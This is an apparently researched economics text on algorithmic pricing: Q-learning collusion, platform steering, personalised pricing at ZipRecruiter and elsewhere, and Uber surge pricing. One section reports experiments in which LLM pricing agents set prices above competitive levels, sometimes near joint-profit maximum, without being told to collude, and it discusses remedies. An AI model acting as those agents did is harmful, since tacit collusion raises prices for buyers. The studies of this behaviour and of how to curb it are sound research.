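Here α is the learning rate, the weight given to new experience, and δ is the value today of a dollar received in the next period. In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

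The two firms from the earlier example show how this formula can discourage price cuts. Suppose both charged $6 in the last period and the program now tries $4.50, for which its current estimate is $700. It earns $40.50 instead of $36. But if its rival has learned to answer price cuts with low prices, the best estimate in the new situation may be only $660. The new estimate for $4.50 is then

0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × (40.50 + 0.95 × 660) ≈ 695

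The estimate falls even though the price cut was profitable that day. If the rival had ignored the cut and the new situation had also been worth $700, the estimate would have risen to about $701. After enough downward corrections, the program stops cutting prices against a rival that punishes price cuts.

In the main experiment, the share of prices chosen at random falls from 100 per cent at the start to about two thirds after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million.

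### Measuring collusion and punishment

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome with a profit index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 per cent at the competitive benchmark and 100 per cent under full collusion. It ranges from 70 to 90 per cent across all combinations of 100 learning rates and 100 amounts of random exploration, and averages 85 per cent over the 1,000 runs of the main experiment.

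The index can be high even when prices are well below the collusive level. In the two-firm example, firms that both charge $5 earn $35 each, so the index is (35 − 32) ÷ (36 − 32), or 75 per cent, but $5 is halfway between the competitive price of $4 and the joint-profit price of $6. Profit changes little near its maximum, so firms can get most of the gains from collusion without charging the full collusive price.

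High profits could also mean that the programs had not learned to undercut each other when doing so would be profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price. In a typical case, both prices started at 1.78 and the other program cut its price to about 1.54, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47. Prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

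Two further checks support the view that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Prices stayed close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible. The same happened when they put little weight on future profits, because the prospect of punishment then does little to deter price cuts.

Adding competitors lowered the index to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Differences in the firms' costs lowered it only modestly. The index fell most when one firm entered and left the market at random, but it stayed well above zero.

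In another version of the experiment, from Klein (2021), *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, the firms take turns setting prices. When only a few prices are possible, they settle into collusion. As the number of possible prices grows, they increasingly end up in price cycles, but average prices are still above the competitive level.

### When costs fall

Prices can also stay high because firms don't pass on savings in full. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs in a simulated market loosely based on companies that sell access to AI models, then cut both firms' costs from 1.00 to 0.70. When each firm could see the other's latest price and change its own every period, one firm's price fell by 55.6 per cent of the cost reduction and the other's by 44.0 per cent.

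Even competing firms needn't pass on a cost reduction in full, so 100 per cent is the wrong baseline. If firms in this simulation could choose any price, competitors would pass on about 94 per cent of the saving, and a monopolist selling both products would pass on only about 24 per cent. The programs passed on a share between these two. These percentages are rough because the programs could change prices only in steps of 0.15, half the cost reduction.

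Tadigotla also varied how old the information about the rival's price was and how often firms could change their own price, in 960 runs. Average consumer surplus was below the competitive benchmark in all 16 versions of the market. The experiment couldn't establish whether delayed information makes infrequent repricing better or worse for buyers, or whether the programs had finished learning.

It also doesn't show why prices were high. Tadigotla cites work from October 2026 by de Moraes and De-Losso, who argue that forcing a price cut after learning has stopped can't show unambiguously that the threat of punishment keeps prices up. A program may respond to a cut with low prices even if that response isn't what stopped its rival from cutting earlier. This objection also applies to Calvano and colleagues' test.

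### Would real firms get this far?

The most serious doubts concern how long the programs take to learn. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle on stable strategies. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a study of faster learning methods, calculates that this would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface for sellers' software allowed at the time.

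Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusion too late to matter to the firm using it. If a dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents, a dollar 100 periods from now is worth less than a cent. A firm that discounts future profits at this rate wouldn't accept hundreds of thousands of periods of experimentation in return for higher profits afterwards.

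Den Boer and colleagues also object that the firms in these experiments are too alike. Both use the same algorithm with the same settings and list of prices, and they start at the same moment. Yet a firm would do better with the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried, so they ask why both firms would stay with Q-learning. In their view, so much coordination suggests that the firms would already need an explicit cartel agreement. They think a more realistic danger is that firms will use software to carry out such an agreement or program it to collude.

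Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Profits begin to rise long before the programs settle on a strategy, and a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. To test how well such training would carry over, they paired programs that had learned against different rivals. The profit index fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance helps, but it doesn't let the software collude from the first day.

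Prices also depend on how the software learns. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what every other price would have earned. When the programs ignore future profits, the second kind reaches competitive prices, while the first can reach much higher ones. High prices can therefore result from a crude learning method, which a firm might replace with a better one.

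These experiments show that collusion by learning algorithms is possible, but not that it is common. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, wrote that nobody had yet documented it in an actual market.

### Pricing agents built on language models

Large language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, an agent received its cost, its own sales and profits, both firms' prices from up to 100 earlier periods, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or say that the rival was a computer.

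The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, while the other added that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales.

Both sets of instructions led to prices above the competitive benchmark. The set that repeated the profit goal, a difference of a few ordinary-looking words, led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the joint-profit level, and total profits were close to the maximum. Those agents also said, when the researchers asked them directly, that lower prices bring more sales, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

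To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for mentions of price wars, most of which expressed a wish to avoid one. They then went back to early periods in each run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set a substantially higher price than it did without the change, which shows that the notes affect prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, so they may explain just a small part of the high prices.

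Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer and much more capable model than GPT-4.

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents with identical goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these features one at a time, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "short-sighted" ones to focus on immediate profit.

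| Competing agents | Price above the competitive benchmark |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
| Two language models, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
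| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents priced at roughly the competitive level. Differences between agents in patience, data or type of algorithm removed much of the price increase, but a difference in model size didn't. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow, which gave them another way to coordinate. Adding a third agent raised prices further, though the agents took longer to settle, and collusion didn't last with five agents.

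Fish and colleagues also paired different pricing agents, and their main results held. The two papers are compatible, because collusion may withstand some differences between agents but not others. Even fragile collusion can raise the prices buyers pay, by 7 or 10 per cent rather than 22 per cent.

The sceptics' point about similarity is weaker here than for Q-learning. Two firms are very unlikely to choose the same learning rate and starting date by chance, but they could easily use the same popular language model. But the instructions in these experiments leave nearly everything to the model, whereas a firm might set price limits or give other instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

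Penalties are another possible remedy. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds a simulated regulator that charges agents for expected damages. The penalties were largest relative to profit when prices stayed above the competitive benchmark and shrank as prices fell towards it. A real regulator, unlike the experimenters, would have to estimate that benchmark.

### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

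A marketplace can change sellers' incentives without inspecting their software. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) study price-directed prominence, in which platforms steer buyers towards cheaper sellers.

In the strictest version, the platform shows buyers only the cheapest offer. Suppose it does this for the two firms in the earlier example and shows each firm half the time if their prices are equal. If both charge $6, each earns $27 on average. A firm that undercuts its rival by a few cents becomes the only visible seller and earns almost $54. Without steering, the most profitable price cut would raise its profit only from $36 to $40.50.

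Hiding a product hurts buyers who would have preferred it. If the price stayed at $6, consumer surplus would fall from $36 to $27. Buyers overall would be better off than under full collusion only if steering pushed the price below about $5.07.

Patient firms may still collude under this rule. A firm that undercuts its rival gains a lot at first, but the rival can then take back the prominent position with its own price cut, so the threat of punishment is also stronger. Johnson and colleagues therefore consider a rule that takes past prices into account. A seller that wins the prominent position by cutting its price has an advantage in keeping it as long as it doesn't raise its price again, so the rival can't easily punish the cut. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, these more elaborate rules were better at lowering prices.

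A platform may not want lower prices. In Brown and MacKay's coercion model, a platform that cares mainly about sellers' profits gains by giving some sellers faster software than others. This weakens competition without any contact between the sellers. A platform that also sells its own products has a reason to keep the fastest software for itself.

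## Field experiments with personalised prices

In theory, personalised prices can help or harm consumers as a group. Randomised tests can show how a real seller's customers respond to prices, but few studies then test the personalised prices that their data recommend. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists eight representative studies of personalised pricing, only two of which used a second experiment to check the results. One of the two is *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022), on pricing at the recruitment website ZipRecruiter.

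### Ten random prices

ZipRecruiter is free for job seekers but charges employers a monthly subscription, which they can cancel at any time. In 2015 small employers paid $99 a month. They were mostly companies with fewer than 50 staff and one to three jobs to fill, and they made up nearly half of the site's customers. A new employer filled in a form about itself and the job, then reached a page where it saw a price and could enter a credit card.

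Between 28 August and 29 September 2015, 7,867 of these employers reached the payment page. The site quoted each of them one of ten monthly prices at random: $19, $39, $59, $79, $99, $159, $199, $249, $299 or $399.

Higher prices put off relatively few employers. At $99, 24 per cent subscribed, compared with 18 per cent at $199 and 11 per cent at $399. Serving one more employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so Dubé and Misra treat revenue as profit. The site earned about $24 per employer shown the $99 price and about $44 per employer shown the $399 price. It had been charging far less than the most profitable uniform price.

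### From a form to a price

Dubé and Misra used 12 answers from the registration form and no cookies or browsing records. The answers included the employer's state, the type of company, the job category, the number of vacancies and the benefits offered. They split the 12 answers into 133 yes-or-no variables, such as whether the employer was a staffing agency.

Their demand model describes each employer with two numbers, a general inclination to subscribe (a) and a sensitivity to price (b):

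chance of subscribing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a + b × price))

Each of the 133 variables can affect both numbers, so there are 266 possible effects to estimate from fewer than 8,000 employers. A model that included all of them would treat many chance patterns as real differences. The researchers therefore used LASSO, a machine-learning method that penalises every effect it includes and drops those that help little with prediction. They ran it 100 times, giving the employers different random weights each time, and each run kept between 58 and 188 effects. The spread of the 100 results shows how uncertain the estimates are.

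An employer's personalised price is the one that maximises expected revenue, which is the price times the chance of subscribing, averaged over the 100 runs. Suppose that for one employer a is −0.6 and b is 0.006, about the average price sensitivity in the data. The chance that this employer subscribes is 23 per cent at $99, 15 per cent at $195 and 7 per cent at $327. Expected revenue is about $23, $28 and $23, and the best price is $195. For an employer with the same a but half the price sensitivity, the best price is twice as high, at $390.

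The table shows the model's predictions for the employers in the first experiment.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Share who subscribe | Revenue per employer quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best uniform price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personalised, with a $499 cap | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 |

Moving to the best uniform price raises ZipRecruiter's profit by 55 per cent. Personalisation raises that higher profit by another 19 per cent, for a total gain of 86 per cent. About two thirds of the total gain therefore comes from a higher price for everybody, which ZipRecruiter could have found without knowing anything about individual employers.

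The 19 per cent gain should also be treated with some caution, because about a quarter of the personalised prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, and employers' responses to them had to be extrapolated from lower prices. ZipRecruiter's managers shared this concern and also worried about annoying customers. They said they were unlikely to charge more than $499, and with that cap the gain falls to 8 per cent.

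### Checking the predictions

The second experiment ran from 27 October to 17 November 2015 with new employers. The site quoted about a quarter of them $99, another quarter $249 and the rest a personalised price of at most $499. The managers chose $249 rather than $327 because it was similar to what other companies in the industry charged and the expected loss of profit was small.

| | $99 | $249 | Personalised |
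|---|---|---|---|
| Small employers in the test | 1,360 | 1,430 | 2,485 |
| Predicted revenue per employer | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |
| Actual revenue per employer | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |
| 95% confidence interval for actual revenue | $20.36–$24.77 | $33.15–$42.42 | $37.49–$45.70 |

The predictions were accurate, especially for the two new pricing schemes. Personalised prices earned 84 per cent more than the $99 price, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They earned 10 per cent more than the $249 price, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.069). Nobody in either experiment was quoted $327 or a price above $499, so the 19 and 86 per cent figures are still untested predictions from the model.

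### How most customers can gain while the total falls

About 63 per cent of the employers would get a personalised price below $327. But Dubé and Misra estimate that personalisation without a cap lowers total consumer surplus by 25 per cent, from $95.22 to $71.41 per employer. This loss of almost $24 is about three times the increase in profit, so total welfare falls too.

Personalised prices can benefit most buyers while reducing buyers' total surplus. Suppose ten companies might buy a service that costs nothing to supply. Two large companies would each pay up to $1,000, six small ones up to $300, and two other small ones up to $230. The most profitable uniform price is $300, at which eight companies buy and the seller earns $2,400. Each large company gets $700 of surplus, and the small ones get none.

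Now suppose the seller can tell large companies from small ones. It charges the large ones $1,000 and the small ones $230, because eight sales at $230 bring in slightly more than six at $300. Six of the ten companies each gain $70, or $420 in total. But the two large companies lose $1,400 between them, so consumer surplus falls from $1,400 to $420.

The estimates for ZipRecruiter also show many small gains and a few large losses. Small companies and those hiring part-time staff were more likely to gain, while companies offering generous job benefits were the most likely to lose.

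A lower quote doesn't benefit an employer that wouldn't subscribe at either price, and only about one in eight employers subscribed in the model. The gains are also measured against the $327 baseline. Every personalised price in the first set of calculations was above ZipRecruiter's original price of $99, so no employer would have been better off than before. Compared with the original price, consumer surplus fell by 47 per cent, according to Dubé and Misra's 2021 working paper.

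Dubé and Misra use $327 because they expect that ZipRecruiter would eventually have found its best uniform price anyway. The company did move towards $327 soon after the first experiment, when it raised its base price to $249, and it kept that price until at least May 2021.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the highest prices. With the $499 cap, consumer surplus is only 2 per cent lower than at a uniform $327, while profit is still 8 per cent higher. Nearly all of the 25 per cent loss therefore comes from employers whose personalised price would be above $499, and the model is least reliable at those prices. A neural network, which is more flexible, also predicted that total consumer surplus would fall, but it gave less extreme values for individual employers.

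### Giving more weight to those with less

Total consumer surplus treats a dollar gained by one customer as exactly offsetting a dollar lost by another. An inequity-averse welfare function gives more weight to customers who have little surplus. Dubé and Misra use a family of such functions based on work by the economist Anthony Atkinson:

welfare = (average of V^r)^(1/r)

V is each customer's surplus, and r expresses how much society dislikes inequality. When r is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of r put more weight on the customers with the least surplus. The formula approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, so economists use that mean when r is 0. When r is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean.

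Suppose two customers have surpluses of $10 and $90 under uniform pricing, and $20 and $60 under personalised pricing. The ordinary average falls from $50 to $40, but the geometric mean rises from $30 to about $35, and the harmonic mean rises from $18 to $30. Someone who judges consumer welfare by either of the last two measures would prefer personalised pricing, even though the customers lose $20 in total.

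The same reversal occurs at ZipRecruiter, depending on the prices that are compared.

| Change in consumer welfare | Ordinary average (r = 1) | Geometric mean (r = 0) | Harmonic mean (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised without a cap, compared with $327 | −25% | +1% | +39% |
| Personalised with a $499 cap, compared with $327 | −2% | +17% | +49% |
| Personalised with a $499 cap, compared with $249 | −11% | −1% | +15% |

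In the first comparison, uncapped personalised prices come out ahead only if r is about 0.06 or lower, which reflects a fairly strong dislike of inequality. In the last comparison, which uses the prices ZipRecruiter actually charged, the uniform price scores slightly higher even on the geometric mean.

These functions measure inequality in the surplus from one product, not inequality in wealth. A rich company that rarely hires, for example, gets little surplus from a recruitment website. Dubé and Misra do find some overlap between the two. The typical employer with a high willingness to pay had about 20 staff, compared with 10 for the typical employer with a low one. Personalisation therefore tended to shift surplus towards smaller companies, though this doesn't show that companies with 10 employees should gain at the expense of those with 20.

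### What happens when the seller has less data

A privacy law might forbid sellers to use some kinds of information to set prices. To study this, Dubé and Misra sorted the registration answers into six groups and calculated prices for 62 combinations of them. Every combination left consumers as a whole with less surplus than a uniform price of $327. Consumers kept 87 per cent of their surplus under uniform pricing with the least harmful combination, which used only the type of employment and the number of vacancies. They kept about 75 per cent when prices used all six groups, and about 70 per cent with the worst combination.

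Giving the seller more data sometimes reduced the harm to consumers. When prices were based only on the benefits an employer offered, adding the type of company and the number of vacancies raised consumer surplus by almost $1 per employer. When prices were based only on the job category, adding the type of employment, the type of company and the number of vacancies made consumers better off by more than $1. In other cases, adding the employer's state or the job category made consumers worse off.

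Partial data probably left very different customers in the same group, as in the earlier six-buyer market. A seller that knows only that a company offers good benefits may charge a high price to a small company that can't afford it. If the seller also knew the company's size, it might lower the price.

A law that banned the use of company type and number of vacancies but allowed the use of benefits would therefore have hurt ZipRecruiter's customers. Other restrictions could have helped them, since total consumer surplus across the 62 combinations tended to be lower when the seller used more variables. Under the inequity-averse measures, however, consumers tended to do better when the seller used more data.

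### One seller, for a few months

ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and they had little opportunity to manipulate the prices they were offered. The site didn't publish its prices, so an employer couldn't easily discover that others had paid less. Lying on the form would also have harmed their search for staff, because the site used the same answers to find suitable candidates. Shoppers can often compare prices more easily, and they may resent paying more than their neighbours. Dubé and Misra warn that such resentment could make customers more sensitive to price in the long run.

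The researchers tracked subscriptions for only four months. At $99, 38 per cent of new subscribers stayed for at least four months, compared with 25 per cent at $399. This difference barely changed which prices were most profitable over the period. But the best uniform price falls from $327 to $261 in a simple calculation that counts all future renewals.

ZipRecruiter's managers expected no reaction from other recruitment websites, because the experiment raised prices and so was unlikely to start a price war. That may be right for a short test, but if ZipRecruiter charged some employers $499 for years, a rival would have good reason to try to win those employers as customers.

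### Two cinemas that both send coupons

Dubé, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons*, ran an experiment on two competing cinemas at once. Working with a large mobile phone company, they sent people coupons that randomly varied the prices of both cinemas, so they could see how demand for one cinema depended on the other's discount as well as its own.

The researchers considered two kinds of targeting. Geographic targeting uses a person's current location, so a cinema can send discounts to people near its rival. Behavioural targeting uses past locations, which can indicate how keen someone is on going to the cinema.

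In an experiment with two competing cinemas, Dubé, Fang and colleagues found that either cinema could raise its profit by sending coupons to people near the other, though the gain was smaller when the other ran its own campaign. They used the results in a structural model to estimate what both cinemas would charge if each set its most profitable prices. Competition made geographic targeting less profitable than it would seem from a test by one cinema alone, but it made behavioural targeting more profitable.

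The difference comes from whether the two cinemas want to offer discounts to the same people. With location targeting, each cinema wants to charge a high price to people standing outside it and a low price to people standing outside the other. Each therefore offers discounts to the other's best customers, as in the earlier example of the two running-shoe sellers, and has to cut prices to keep its own. With behavioural targeting, both cinemas want to give discounts to the same people and charge the rest more, so neither has much reason to undercut the other's high prices.

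When the cinemas in the model could choose their method, both chose behavioural targeting alone. They could have combined it with customers' current location, but using the extra data would have made competition tougher. An experiment on a company's own prices can therefore overstate or understate how profitable personalisation would be. Estimates of consumer surplus from such experiments, including ZipRecruiter's, can also be too high or too low. The cinemas' final prices are simulated, though, because the researchers set the coupons and didn't observe the managers responding to each other.

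### Coupons for 20 million shoppers

A more recent test took place at a large American online retailer of home decor. The retailer emails its customers a daily coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 per cent off an entire order, and the discount varies by customer. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, designed a new system for choosing the coupons. In May and June 2024, the retailer randomly assigned half of its 20 million customers to the new system and left the other half with the old one.

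The new system uses 61 variables, including recent purchases, visits to the shopping cart and opened emails, to estimate each customer's chance of buying with each coupon. The simplest version multiplies this chance by the share of the price the customer would pay, then picks the coupon with the highest result. If a customer's chance of buying on a given day is 1 per cent with the 12 per cent coupon and 1.2 per cent with the 20 per cent coupon, the larger discount is better for the retailer, since 0.80 × 1.2 is more than 0.88 × 1. If the larger coupon raises the chance only to 1.05 per cent, the smaller one is better.

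Over 11 days, the new system produced 4.5 per cent more revenue and 5.6 per cent more profit than the old one, with the same budget for discounts. The retailer sent only about 12 per cent more coupons for 12 per cent off, but revenue from orders that used them tripled. Baek and colleagues conclude that the system gave small discounts to people who would have bought anyway and the largest ones to people who needed a reason to buy.

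The old system already varied its coupons between rough groups of customers, mostly by how long they had been with the retailer and how much they spent. The experiment therefore measures the value of finer personalisation, and the gain over a single coupon for everyone could be larger or smaller. Baek and colleagues report the retailer's revenue and profit but not consumer surplus, so it is unclear whether shoppers as a group gained. A customer who gets 12 per cent off a $200 order instead of 15 per cent pays $6 more, while others pay less or buy something they would otherwise have skipped.

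Unlike the employers on ZipRecruiter, these shoppers could influence their prices fairly easily. The system tended to give larger discounts to people who clicked on emails, visited their carts and often used coupons. Someone who put a lamp in the cart and waited might well get a better offer.

Past discounts also affected how customers responded to new ones. For 11 days, the retailer sent random coupons to a separate group of 150,000 customers. Among those who received a 12 or 15 per cent coupon, purchases were 30 per cent more frequent if they hadn't received a better one in the previous four days. The size of this effect varied a lot with the number of days considered, but the result suggests that generous coupons make later, smaller ones less attractive.

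A retailer that plans ahead might therefore hold back its best offers. Baek and colleagues model customers who remember the best coupon of the last three days. In this model, it can be optimal to offer 15 per cent off for three days, 12 per cent for the next three and 20 per cent for one day. The system in the experiment looked only one day ahead.

Effects on customers can take much longer than 11 days to appear. An earlier field experiment tested personalised promotions on a Chinese platform with more than 50 million active users. The promotions raised both the retailer's revenue and customers' satisfaction, according to the University of Illinois. RetailWire reports that the revenue gains grew at first and then shrank, while the satisfaction gains became clear only after about nine months.

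## Estimates of surge and personalised pricing in ride-hailing

Ride-hailing fares affect where drivers go and how long everyone nearby waits, so a test that shows random customers different fares can't capture the full effect of surge pricing. Economists have instead built structural models of whole cities. One model, based on Uber's records, implies that surge pricing helps riders and slightly harms drivers.

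### The wild goose chase

Suppose a town has 100 drivers, the average ride lasts 15 minutes, and the app always sends the nearest free driver. The more drivers are free, the closer the nearest one is likely to be. In this example, the average pickup time is 20 minutes divided by the square root of the number of free drivers, so quadrupling the number of free drivers halves the pickup time.

| Free drivers | Average pickup time | Drivers on their way to a pickup | Drivers carrying passengers | Trips per hour |
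|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 minutes | 16 | 59 | 237 |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 21 | 63 | 252 |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 38 | 58 | 230 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 57 | 42 | 170 |

The town's 100 drivers complete 252 trips an hour when 16 of them are free at any moment. If so many people request rides that only one driver is free, more than half of the drivers are on their way to distant passengers, and the town gets a third fewer trips. Riders wait four times as long, and drivers earn less because they spend less of their time on paid trips.

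When drivers are scarce, they have to travel further to pick up passengers, which leaves even fewer cars available. Economists call this a wild goose chase. A higher fare can end it by persuading some people to travel later or by other means. This frees up drivers, so a town can get more trips at the higher fare than at the lower one.

In *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2016), Castillo and Weyl credit the idea of the wild goose chase to Richard Arnott, who described it for taxis in 1996. Arnott didn't consider it a serious problem, because the same market could also settle into a better state. Castillo and Weyl show that when the fare is too low for demand and the app sends a car immediately, the wild goose chase is the only possible equilibrium.

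Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017) describe two ways a ride-hailing company can avoid "wild goose chases", in which a shortage of idle drivers forces it to send cars to distant passengers. It can charge a single fare that is high enough for the busiest hour, but then people pay too much at quiet times. Or it can use surge pricing, which raises the fare only when drivers are scarce. Surge pricing can therefore lead to lower average fares than a single fare set for the busiest hour.

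### A model of Uber in Houston

Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's data to estimate the effects of surge pricing. According to Castillo's October 2020 draft, the data cover about half a million trips in central Houston between 16 March and 8 April 2017. Lyft, Uber's main rival, did not operate there at the time, so the model doesn't have to account for people switching between apps.

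Uber divided the area into 1,681 hexagons, each about 400 metres across, and updated the surge multiplier in each one every two minutes. The fare was

fare = $2.30 + multiplier × (normal fare − $2.30)

where $2.30 is a booking fee. A five-mile trip lasting 15 minutes normally cost $9.30, and with a multiplier of 1.5 it cost $12.80. About 78 per cent of riders who opened the app saw a multiplier of 1, which means no surge.

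Riders in the model first decide whether to open the app, based on the fares and waits they expect. Once they see the actual fare and pickup time, they decide whether to request a trip. The chance of a request depends on

value of the trip = other factors − 0.0476 × fare in dollars − 0.1164 × pickup time in minutes

On average, an extra minute of waiting puts riders off about as much as an extra $2.45 on the fare. That is equivalent to $147 an hour, several times the average wage in Houston. Castillo suggests the figure is high because people often take an Uber when time is especially valuable, such as on the way to a flight, and because some trips carry several people.

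The effect of fares on demand is difficult to estimate because fares rise when many people want a ride, so a simple comparison could suggest that high fares attract riders. Castillo addresses this problem by using Uber's rounding of its multipliers to the nearest tenth. Nearly identical conditions could produce multipliers of 1.24 and 1.26, which riders saw as 1.2 and 1.3. In one example, a five-mile trip cost $10.70 at the lower multiplier and $11.40 at the higher one. Comparing requests in such cases isolates the effect of price. On average, a 10 per cent higher fare reduced requests by only about 1.8 per cent.

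People respond more strongly to prices they know in advance. In 2017 Uber gave randomly chosen riders in five Latin American cities a discount of 10 or 20 per cent for a week. Their response implies that a 10 per cent fare increase would reduce trips by about 6 per cent in the longer run, and Castillo uses this figure for Houston.

Drivers in the model start work if they expect to earn enough, then tend to move towards places with higher earnings. If a driver is equally likely to go in four directions and earnings in one of them rise by $3, the chance that the driver goes there increases from 25 to 30 per cent. The app offers each trip to the nearest driver. If that driver doesn't accept, the app offers it to the next nearest, up to 10 kilometres away.

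Castillo simulates all of this in two-minute steps and adjusts riders' and drivers' expectations until they match what happens in the simulation. With Uber's real surge algorithm, the simulated multipliers have almost the same distribution as the actual multipliers in Houston.

### Surge pricing compared with a uniform fare

The counterfactual is a city with a constant multiplier, so the result depends on where that multiplier is set. Castillo assumes that Uber would choose the level. In the October 2020 draft, Uber picks the multiplier that is best for riders as a group, which is 1.253. The five-mile trip would then always cost $11.07, more than the $9.30 that most riders saw under surge pricing. With a lower uniform fare, too many drivers would be making long drives to pick up riders at busy times.

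In the published version, surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15 per cent of gross revenue compared with a uniform fare. Riders gain 3.57 per cent of gross revenue, while drivers lose 0.98 per cent and Uber loses 0.50 per cent. On a $12 fare, close to the average in Houston, riders gain about 43 cents, drivers lose 12 cents and Uber loses 6 cents.

Uber may accept lower profits now because satisfied riders are more likely to come back. The October 2020 draft supports this explanation, as it found that Uber's overall price level was far below the most profitable level but almost exactly at the level best for riders.

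That draft also explains why surge pricing affects riders and drivers so differently. Surge pricing helps everyone if the average multiplier is the same as under a uniform fare. Drivers save about five times as much time per trip as riders, but riders value each minute far more. Surge pricing also gives scarce cars to the people willing to pay the most, rather than to whoever is nearby, as a uniform fare does. These improvements are worth about 6.4 per cent of gross revenue.

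Without surge pricing, Uber would raise its average fare, and drivers would receive part of the increase. Surge pricing saves drivers time, but they lose this extra income, which is worth more to them. The higher uniform fare would also leave more drivers available. Castillo finds that riders wait longer on average under surge pricing than they would at a uniform multiplier of 1.253, and that they benefit overall only because they pay less.

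In the published version, riders at all income levels gain. In the October 2020 draft, which estimates riders' income from their home neighbourhood, low-income riders gain the most because they care most about price, while the richest riders are roughly indifferent. In an earlier draft from January 2020, one group loses: people who want a ride during a few particularly busy hours on Fridays and Saturdays.

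Among drivers, those who work long hours lose the most, especially women. Similarly, a study of two Chinese cities found that full-time drivers benefited least from surge pricing and part-time drivers benefited most, although drivers' total income could rise (UCLA Anderson Review, *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers*).

It is more certain that riders gain than that drivers as a group lose. Castillo's October 2020 draft repeats the calculations with other assumptions, and riders gain in all of them. But drivers also gain, by about 1 per cent of gross revenue, if a 10 per cent fare increase reduces trips by 10 per cent in the longer run rather than by 6 per cent. Uber itself assumed a 12 per cent reduction in its models.

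The estimates also come from a city with only one ride-hailing app. With two apps, a company might hesitate to raise fares during a shortage, because riders could switch to its rival and occupy the drivers who work for both.

### Why older figures are higher

Many discussions of surge pricing still cite early drafts of Castillo's paper. The abstract of the 2019 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019), puts riders' gain at 6.52 per cent of gross revenue, more than 80 per cent higher than the published figure.

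| Effect of surge pricing, as a share of gross revenue | 2019 draft | January 2020 draft | October 2020 draft | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | +6.52% | +6.97% | +5.25% | +3.57% |
| Drivers | −1.63% | −1.97% | −1.81% | −0.98% |
| Uber | −1.18% | −1.42% | −1.77% | −0.50% |
| Total welfare | +3.66% | +3.53% | +1.59% | +2.15% |

The parts don't add up exactly to the total, mainly because the drafts also count sales tax.

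Castillo made several important changes between the January and October drafts of 2020. The January draft assumed that riders respond to fares in the same way whatever their income, while the October draft allows richer riders to care less about price and more about time. The January draft also assumed that a 10 per cent rise in earnings increases the supply of drivers by about 4 per cent, based on experiments in Latin America. The October draft raises this figure to 12 per cent, based on an experiment in Boston.

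The third change is in how Uber chooses the uniform fare. In Castillo's January version, Uber weighs its own profit against the interests of riders and drivers, while in the October version it considers only riders. Because Castillo made these changes together, the totals don't show how much each one mattered.

The same groups gain and lose in all four versions. But the estimate of riders' gain fell by almost half between January 2020 and publication, so even the published figure is better read as a rough estimate than a precise measurement.

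### What UberX is worth

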